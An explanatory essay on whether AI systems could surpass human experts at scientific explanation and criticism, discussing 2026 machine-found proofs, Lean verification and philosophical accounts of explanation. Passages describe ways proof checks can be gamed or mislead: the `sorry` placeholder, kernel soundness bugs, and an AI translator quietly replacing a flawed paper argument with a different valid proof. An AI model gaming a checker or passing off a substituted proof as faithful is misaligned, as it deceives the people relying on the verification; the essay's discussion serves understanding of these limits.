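# Could AI systems become superhuman at scientific explanation and criticism?

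## Proof, checking, explanation and criticism as separate tasks

Science needs correct results, but it also needs people who can explain them and find their faults. The question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could surpass the best human experts at explanation and criticism became pressing in 2026, when such systems proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Often, a computer had checked the proof before any person understood it. In the past, whoever proved a hard theorem usually understood it too, because there was hardly any other way to find the proof. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) predicted in March that mathematicians would increasingly encounter proofs produced without the reasoning people need to discover and understand them.

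Most of these systems are language models, programs trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which can then write, answer questions and work through problems. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system trained this way gets good at whatever the reward measures, so it matters whether the reward tracks correct proofs, good explanations or sound criticism.

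### What counts as success

Proving a mathematical claim means giving an argument that it follows from things already accepted, and the prover succeeds if the argument holds. The closest counterpart elsewhere in science is a result supported by adequate evidence.

Verification means establishing that a claim is correct. Researchers can do this by having an expert read the work, repeating an experiment or, in mathematics, running a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that checks formal proofs, in which every step follows by a stated rule. Mathematicians write and check such proofs in proof assistants, which are software such as Lean. A verifier succeeds by accepting correct claims and rejecting incorrect ones, which does not require understanding why a correct claim is correct.

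An explanation is an account of why something is so, and it succeeds if it lets its reader answer new questions about the matter. Understanding is what such a reader gains, and it includes being able to explain a result, say where it would fail and use its ideas elsewhere. Exposition is the written or spoken presentation, which can be good or bad for the same explanation. Mathematicians have long distinguished understanding from checking. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote a 1950 remark by Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of mainly French mathematicians, that a reader who has only verified a proof step by step has not really understood it. According to Bourbaki, the reader must also see which ideas led to this chain of deductions rather than any other.

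Criticism means finding what is wrong, missing, unsupported or unimportant in a claim, and includes proposing a better rival account. A critic succeeds by finding real, important faults without obscuring them with unimportant objections.

These definitions distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified if its correctness has been checked by accepted methods, whether or not anyone can explain it. A verified finding is also understood if members of the scientific community can explain, defend and contest it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem. A valid but opaque machine proof in 1990 would have settled whether the theorem was true, but mathematicians would still have lacked the ideas that made the actual proof important.

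"Superhuman" means better than the best human experts at the same task, on the same test. A system can therefore be superhuman at proof and mediocre at explanation.

### One theorem, two proofs

Adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, gives the totals 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which are the first five squares. The theorem is that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n². Checking individual cases cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many. ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) gives one proof by algebra and another by picture.

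The algebraic proof uses mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every positive whole number by proving it for 1 and then proving that each case leads to the next. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². The theorem therefore holds for every positive whole number.

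For the picture, start with one pebble in a corner. Wrap three pebbles round it in an L-shape to make a 2 × 2 square, then five more to make a 3 × 3 square, then seven. Here each digit is a pebble and marks the layer to which it belongs:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

To enlarge a square of side n, one adds n pebbles along one side, n along the other and a single pebble in the corner. That makes 2n + 1, the next odd number.

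Readers of either proof know the theorem, which is enough to answer many follow-up questions. For example, they can find the sum of the first n even numbers by noting that each even number is one more than an odd number, which gives n² + n. ThatsMaths gets the same answer by adding a column to the picture, but the picture isn't necessary. A fair test of an explanation has to avoid questions that can be answered from the theorem alone.

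A better question is which numbers add up to the cubes as odd numbers add up to the squares. The theorem doesn't help answer it. A reader who has seen the L-shapes can imagine adding a shell to a cube of side n, and count three faces of n² blocks, three edges of n blocks and one corner block. The first four shells contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, and the running totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64. A reader who uses the induction only as a check gets no such lead. The induction also requires someone to have guessed n² beforehand, whereas the picture could have led them to the formula.

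The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². *The two-sided approximation and counting method* (2022) finds that the induction proof of this theorem does not explain why it holds. That verdict is a little too quick. Sangwin and Tanswell (2023), in *Developing new picture proofs*, compared many proofs of the theorem and concluded that the induction and the picture proof, which builds a square from L-shapes, rest on the same idea: neighbouring squares differ by an odd number, (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. A reader who asks why the algebra worked can extract that idea and extend it to cubes, though the picture makes the idea hard to miss.

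Other proofs use different ideas and teach readers to do different things. If we write the first n odd numbers in a row, and again underneath in reverse, each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n². Sangwin and Tanswell point out that this trick works for any list of numbers with equal steps. A reader who knows it can quickly sum 5 + 8 + 11 + 14 (four columns of 19, halved, give 38), but learns nothing from it about cubes. So we can't fully answer which proof explains best without knowing what the reader will want to do next.

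How well a proof explains depends on its presentation as well as its idea. One proof fits four staircases of pebbles together into a larger square, and Sangwin and Tanswell report that adding two sentences of explanation significantly changed how much it helped students. Pictures are not always the better choice. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021), Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues showed 38 research mathematicians pairs of arguments for one small fact about an equation and asked which argument explained it better. The visual argument came eighth out of nine. However, it involved deforming a cube, which is much harder to take in than nested L-shapes, and a single example cannot show how well pictures explain in general.

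Critics would check different things in the two proofs. In the induction, they would check whether the starting case had been verified. Suppose someone claims that the sum is n² + 1. The step from one case to the next still works, because adding 2n + 1 to n² + 1 gives (n + 1)² + 1. The proof fails only at the starting case, n = 1, where the sum is 1 but the formula gives 2.

A critic should ask how four layers in the picture can establish anything about the four-hundredth. Counting n + n + 1 pebbles answers this, but the count looks very much like the induction step again. Philosophers disagree about a similar staircase picture for 1 + 2 + … + n, which Cain (2018) discusses in *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof*. Some think the picture encodes an induction, others that it suggests one, and the philosopher James Robert Brown that it needs none. On Cain's account of Brown's view, the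 viewer never notices how many rows the drawing has, so the conclusion holds for any number of rows. Cain allows that a trained reader may still be doing an induction without thinking about it.

Sangwin and Tanswell's article also records a criticism of a proof. One of the two had turned a zigzag picture into an algebraic argument, and a reader pointed out that it worked only when n was even. The theorem was true, and a small change of terms repaired the proof. A proof assistant would have rejected the original argument at the faulty step. It would not have assessed other possible criticisms, such as that the zigzag idea seems to have no use beyond this theorem, or that a better proof exists. *On 'Sums of the first n integers'* (Stephenson, 2023) credits Sangwin with twenty different proofs of the theorem.

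It is hard to measure whether a reader has understood a proof. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, describe three methods: asking readers how well they understood, giving them a comprehension test, and having experts compare summaries written by the readers. An earlier study they cite found a correlation of only 0.28 between test scores and summary scores, so these two methods may be measuring different parts of understanding. They also cite work in which undergraduates compared proofs of the odd-numbers theorem and gave much the same answers whether asked about rigour or insight. A learner's feeling that a proof is illuminating is therefore weak evidence that it has explained anything.

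### Thurston's measure of progress

The best-known case for putting understanding first is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the geometer William Thurston. Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", and rejected the picture of them as producers of theorems.

One piece of evidence was the controversy over the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof with a massive computation. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, not because they seriously doubted the result.

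A more telling case comes from mathematics done without computers. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay away. Interesting questions remained, but the papers were hard to follow without the right background, and newcomers saw little credit left to win. When Thurston later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes that tried to convey his thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. The foliations episode is one person's recollection, but it shows that correct theorems can be presented in a way that reduces the number of people able to use them.

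Thurston also noticed that a good name helps people pass an idea on. The word "manifold", for example, stands in for a long technical condition involving ten determinants. This is a case of compression, which means shortening a proof or theory by naming a repeated piece once and reusing the name.

Later readers often forget that Thurston's essay was a response to criticism. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example, complaining of a proof "never fully published". In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician as extraordinarily powerful as Thurston should be careful about extrapolating to the needs of others. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, warn against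 drawing general conclusions from such quotations, since mathematicians' opinions about proof are diverse and unstable. Thurston's measure is best read as a proposal about what mathematics is for, not as a report of what all mathematicians want. It doesn't remove the need for careful proofs, as Thurston insists in the essay.

### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned a similar view into something closer to a production line. In an essay of August 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps amending it as failures come to light. The result is a chain of five stages:

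1. Proof generation. A person or a machine produces a purported solution.
2. Verification. Mathematicians already receive a steady stream of false proofs of famous conjectures, so somebody or something has to establish which solutions are correct.
3. Exposition. A correct proof may be long and opaque even to the people who prompted the machine, so it needs a write-up from which others can learn.
4. Publication and acceptance. Editors and referees assess the work, and other mathematicians digest it and build it into their own.
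5. Absorption into the standard theory of the field, which Tao calls canonicalization. Over years, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to its neighbours and teach it.

The L-shapes are an example of the end of this chain. Sangwin and Tanswell trace them to Nicomachus of Gerasa, around 100 CE, and they are still in use.

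If AI speeds up the early stages but not the later ones, work piles up between them. Tao saw this beginning at the Erdős problems database, a public collection of open problems. It already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and experts had not volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs had said they were not qualified to judge them.

Explanation happens mainly in the third and fifth stages. Criticism has no separate stage. Referees practise it before publication, but a reader can find a gap at any point, and choosing the right proof over the first one is also a critical judgement. Tao thinks canonicalization is the most valuable stage and the least open to optimisation by AI tools. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and the essay includes no test that could show it to be wrong.

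Tao concludes from the chain that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. He considers even a formally verified proof "incomplete" as long as nobody can explain it properly. This is a standard for what a community should accept, but an unexplained proof that passes the checker still establishes its theorem.

### Two senses of "superhuman explanation"

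Superhuman explanation could mean that an AI system explains results to people better than any person does, or that it has explanations no person could follow. Claims about it are often ambiguous between the two, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

A natural way to test how well a system explains things to people is to give one group of readers its account of a result, give a comparable group the best account a human expert can write, and ask both groups new questions. The system is superhuman if its readers reliably do better than readers of the strongest human expositors. What people can take in limits how well any system can do on this test, but there may be a lot of room for improvement within that limit because much human exposition is poor. Thurston thought that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little of value from it.

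Whether an AI system could explain something that no human understands depends on what counts as an explanation. Mejía Ramos and colleagues distinguish "epistemic" accounts, on which a proof explains only if it gives understanding to some particular reader, from "ontic" accounts, on which it can explain whether or not anyone understands it. A system could explain something that no human understands only on an ontic account, or if the reader were another machine.

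Human judges are badly placed to separate how well an argument explains a fact from how easy the argument is to read. Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked mathematicians to consider which of nine arguments best explained a fact, and to disregard how any audience might receive them. Two of the arguments were mathematically the same and differed only in how much detail they spelled out. Scores across the nine ranged from −2.70 to 1.52. The terser version got the highest score, and the more detailed one got −0.18. Ease of reading apparently affected the mathematicians' judgments even though they had been told to ignore it.

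Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain and defend one's work is a marker of understanding that, for now, separates people from machines. Judging a system this way requires a listener who can follow its defence. If no one can, people can only test its understanding indirectly, by checking whether it answers new questions, predicts where a result would fail and applies an idea in another field. A system could pass all of these tests and still add nothing to the findings people understand, because people understand a finding only when they can explain it themselves.

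## What a machine-checked proof certifies and what it leaves out

In 2026, proof checkers established several famous theorems from arguments that nobody had read in full. What people learn from such a check depends on what the checker examines and what it assumes.

### From search to checked proof

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and explained how its systems had found it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's systems proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

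The search used agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which relays OpenAI's figures, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code, and message other agents in their group. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents, which sent roughly 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours.

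OpenAI published the argument as a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical language. Its GPT-6 Astra model also translated the argument into Lean in another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) puts the Lean version at 616,000 lines. Such translation used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). This year Anthropic's systems wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

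In Lean, the theorem about odd numbers from the previous section could look like this:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2*k + 1) = n^2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. `Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and 2k + 1 turns these into the first n odd numbers. The remaining lines are the proof by induction. The `zero` line proves the starting case, which in Lean is n = 0. The `succ` line proves the step from n to n + 1, where `ih` is the assumption that the formula holds for n. `simp` and `ring` call programs that do routine algebra.

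Nobody has to trust those programs, because they must produce a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by one of Lean's fixed rules. As Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), a proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it.

An AI system translates a long paper by writing Lean code, running it, and revising it in response to the error messages until Lean accepts all of it.

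### What people still have to trust or read

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask when told that Lean has checked a theorem. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the code prove exactly that formal statement? And does the kernel accept the proof only because of a bug?

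A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Buzzard gives a line of Lean that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts a proof of the wrong statement. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, had a loophole in its version of the Navier–Stokes problem until April 2026.

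Long statements are even harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

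Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper.

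Compiling is mechanical, but it can take hardware that few mathematicians have. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's Fermat proof. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he used it to confirm that the code compiled.

Every formal proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and can list the ones a theorem depends on. A simple way to cheat is to use `sorry`, a placeholder that Dan Abramov's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) shows can close any goal without proving anything. A theorem that relies on `sorry` compiles with a warning, but its list of axioms contains an extra entry. The standard axioms should worry few mathematicians. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed that a logic closely related to Lean's can be translated into ordinary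 set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition, and an unrelated bug made that version of Nanoda accept the faulty expression. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a report.

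Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by the second checker. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that Nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a false theorem that somebody believed. But it does suggest that a second checker is useful if its users keep it up to date.

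Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one called con-leche and proved that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Bugs could remain in the compiler and other software that con-leche depends on. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that Breitner guarded against these by using AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, since the same fault is unlikely to affect both versions. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

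These checks were soon applied to a much larger proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favor. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so experts had vetted it beforehand. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the library's statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms. Very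 little doubt remains about this theorem. The classification of finite simple groups will be less certain than this until somebody reads those 5,600 lines.

### Lean may have checked a different argument

A Lean proof certifies a theorem, but not the paper that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this with some simple examples and then with OpenAI's proof.

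For example, it is true that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A bad proof of this claim factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When GPT-6 Astra was given the bad proof and asked to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

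They found two mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code and the paper. One is in a lemma about an auxiliary equation, where the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean code needs m + 5. This comes from a small difference in how the two bound an infinite sum. The paper uses terms that shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the code uses the inverse fourth power.

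The other, more substantial mismatch is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the code uses a longer argument that needs only the easiest case of that theorem, presumably because that case is easier to formalise.

This happens because the translation loop stops when Lean accepts any proof of the statement, without testing whether the reasoning matches the paper's. If the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

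Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The first mismatch looks harmless because the functions in that lemma have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more makes little difference. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That claim concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found each of the two in just over three minutes, although checking them by hand took much longer. Still, anyone who wants to know why the theorem holds will read the paper, which Lean has not checked.

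### Earlier proofs that were too long to read

Mathematicians had accepted computer proofs before, but people had devised the strategy for those proofs. In 1976, Appel and Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to nearly two thousand configurations of regions, which a computer then checked. According to Gamburd, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko soon asked whether a proof that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof, a question that has come up again in later arguments about AI. Haken was less troubled. He told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it.

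Gamburd answers Tymoczko that people understood the parts that mattered, and that the computer's part of the work was tedious rather than deep. The same is true of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. People could already explain how the proof worked when a computer finished checking the formal version in 2014.

The mathematician Peter Scholze still had some doubts about one of his own theorems, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified the proof and simplified it without fully understanding it. People were therefore checking proofs they didn't fully understand before the AI proofs of 2026, though Scholze had at least written this argument himself.

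Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Unlike Haken's 30,000 pages, these lines contain the ideas as well as the routine work.

### How soon people understood the proofs of 2026

The year's main results differed widely in what their authors released and how far people had got with them by early December.

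| Result | What came out | What people had by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 166-page paper, 616,000 lines of Lean | The main ideas within weeks, a simplified proof after 80 days |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's related blowup results | Three results with Lean-checked proofs | An author who could explain the main ideas in half an hour |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | Lean-checked refutation | Simpler proofs within days |
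| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Computer-checked proof | Acceptance by an expert committee the next month |
| Riemann hypothesis | Four-page note, 17 million lines of Lean | An incomplete guide written with AI |

When Gamburd wrote, not long after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, nobody had publicly said that they had read the paper in full, but mathematicians were already working with parts of it. In September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, picked out two features of the flow. Near the blowup point it is perfectly symmetric about an axis, and its speeds grow at particular rates that differ by direction. They asked what would happen if a flow with those features had a real-analytic force. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere, whereas a merely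 smooth force can fade to exactly zero outside a chosen region.

They argue that an analytic force makes the flow analytic at every moment before the blowup. Since the core is exactly symmetric, rigidity makes the whole flow around it symmetric. They then prove that a symmetric flow with those growth rates never reaches infinite speed. A zero force is also analytic, so OpenAI's construction cannot work without its force.

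Constantin and colleagues said they had not verified OpenAI's proof, but they could say where its method would fail, which is part of understanding a result. The Lean kernel had checked every step of the proof, but that check gave no information about the method's limits. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup without any force, using a different kind of flow, one that repeats itself at ever smaller scales.

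Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, went furthest in making OpenAI's proof readable. They published an exposition in two parts, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) in September and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) in November. On 27 November they published a self-contained version, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026).

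The idea of the proof is to start with a swirling flow that speeds up as it shrinks towards a point. This flow doesn't satisfy the equations because it leaves a stress unaccounted for, and that stress becomes infinite at the blowup. The proof then adds rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels the stress. The remainder is smooth and becomes the outside force.

Lei and Ren kept two of OpenAI's central ideas, including the use of two families of pulses to match the stress. They dropped three stages of the original construction and replaced an infinite series of corrections with a finite procedure. They also obtained an estimate, which they had not found in the original, of how the size of the force near the blowup depends on the background flow. Their version still fills more than a hundred pages, but it is early work on what Tao calls finding the right proof rather than the first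 one.

AI helped at least one reader outside the field. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) came from four days of work with an AI collaborator on a problem its author had left in 1998. It describes in one sentence how inward flow spins up the core of OpenAI's flow and fluid leaves along the axis.

For Buckmaster and Alpöge's earlier results, a person already had the explanation when the proof came out. With help from AI and Lean, they had extended a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years with pencil and paper. Gamburd relays Tao's recollection that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him by phone in half an hour, though few other listeners could have kept up as well. Buckmaster still wanted the machine check, and according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he held back a fourth result because Lean had not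 finished verifying it.

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in computer science, must take exponentially long in the worst case. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The form of the problem probably helped them simplify it. Refuting a claim that no fast method exists requires producing one, and people can follow a method step by step and look for parts to remove.

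Many of OpenAI's other papers were harder to read. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) found most or all of the October papers then available hard to read even for experts. A colleague had gotten Claude to produce a better-written version of one of them, and the blogger wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. At least some of the difficulty came from poor exposition that another AI system could improve.

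OpenAI's October proof established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The formal statement needs expert readers more than usual, because someone has to decide whether the object in the proof is the theory that physicists had in mind. Dan Kagan-Kans, in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The committee also complained about something a proof checker does not check. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

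The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case. Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Pagel cites Alpöge's estimate that a human-readable version would run past 250,000 pages. Leo Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so an expert's involvement throughout did not produce a readable proof. On the same day, a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared online, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

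On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also released an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long as the compact one. The shortest version of a proof is evidently not the easiest to follow, which makes it harder to measure how well a proof is organised.

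The other effort is a guide that Rubinstein wrote in ordinary mathematical language with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, at 164 pages, appeared one day after Alpöge's announcement, and the second, at 265 pages, appeared a day later. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore learn how the argument ends, but they still depend on the Lean code for most of what leads up to it.

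Lean doesn't certify the guide either. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating a formal proof back into prose raises the same difficulty as translating prose into Lean, since someone has to check that the two mean the same thing. For now, Rubinstein or any reader willing to work through 265 pages alongside the code has to do that checking.

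## Why a correct prediction is not yet an explanation

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without anyone learning why. Natural scientists do something roughly equivalent when they test a theory's predictions against observations. An AI system can do very well at this and still offer no account of why things happen. Whether it has explained anything depends on what an explanation has to contain. Philosophers disagree about that, but each of their main answers suggests a test that a machine could pass or fail.

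### Deriving an event from laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent debate begins with a model whose most influential advocate was Carl Hempel. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) discusses a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury briefly drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. It then rises because the mercury warms too and expands more than the glass. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explaining the drop and the rise means deducing them from general laws about heat and expansion, together with the particular conditions of the thermometer and the water.

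Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for explaining an event. Its description must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. They thought the same conditions apply to predictions, so the same deduction explains the event if it has already happened and predicts it if it hasn't. An accurate forecast may still not be an explanation, because the forecaster may not have relied on any stated law.

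A machine passes Hempel's test if it writes down laws and conditions from which the result follows. Many programs search data for a formula that fits, but Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that such a formula may have no basis in theory. They describe two programs that use theory as well as data. AI-Descartes generates formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover to check whether they follow from known theory, while AI-Hilbert uses the data and the theory together during the search. Both work only on particular kinds of problem in the physical sciences. Checking against known theory can also reject a correct formula when the theory is wrong, as a check against classical physics would have rejected Planck's radiation law in 1900.

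The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows that a deduction can satisfy all four of Hempel's conditions without being an explanation. A pole 10 metres tall stands in sunlight, with the sun 45° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of 45°, which is 10 metres. This deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also use the same equation to deduce the pole's height from the shadow, and that deduction satisfies all four conditions too. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. To explain that, we would have to say something about whoever built it.

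### Asking what would happen if something changed

James Woodward argues that an explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different. The main example in his *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists derive the field by treating the wire as many tiny charges and adding up their contributions. They find that it is proportional to λ/r, where λ is the charge per metre and r is the distance from the wire, so doubling the charge doubles the field and doubling the distance halves it. The same method gives the field if someone bends the wire into a circle or replaces it with a sphere. It also shows that some things make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

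Some "what if" questions are misleading. Storms often follow a fall in the barometer, so someone who had only the records might conclude that there would have been no storm without the fall. Woodward therefore considers only interventions, which are changes to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing. Moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't stop the storm. Similarly, sawing a flagpole in half shortens its shadow, but sloping the ground to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the pole's height.

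The relationship also has to still hold under the intervention, a property Woodward calls invariance. All the coins in my pocket may be dimes, but putting a penny in my pocket won't turn it into a dime. Woodward thinks answering a range of these questions is enough for an explanation, even where no law of nature is available, as in much of social science.

This account is the easiest to turn into an exam. The examiner thinks of a change that the system has never seen, asks what will happen, and then makes the change. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) emphasises predictive accuracy under new interventions for a similar reason. It contrasts this with NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks based on altered laws of physics, where a system passes mainly by writing down the right equation. However many questions the exam has, though, a system could pass it without explaining anything by using a long enough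 table of recorded answers.

### Unity, resistance to change and skill

Philip Kitcher argued in papers of 1981 and 1989 that science explains by deriving as many phenomena as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Newton used one pattern for falling apples, tides and the moon. The table does not explain by this standard, because it needs a new entry for every case. To apply the standard to a machine, we would count how many separate rules it uses across its tasks, which is close to asking how far its knowledge can be compressed. Woodward cautions that breadth is different from invariance, because a generalisation can describe many systems correctly and still stop holding when someone intervenes on one of them.

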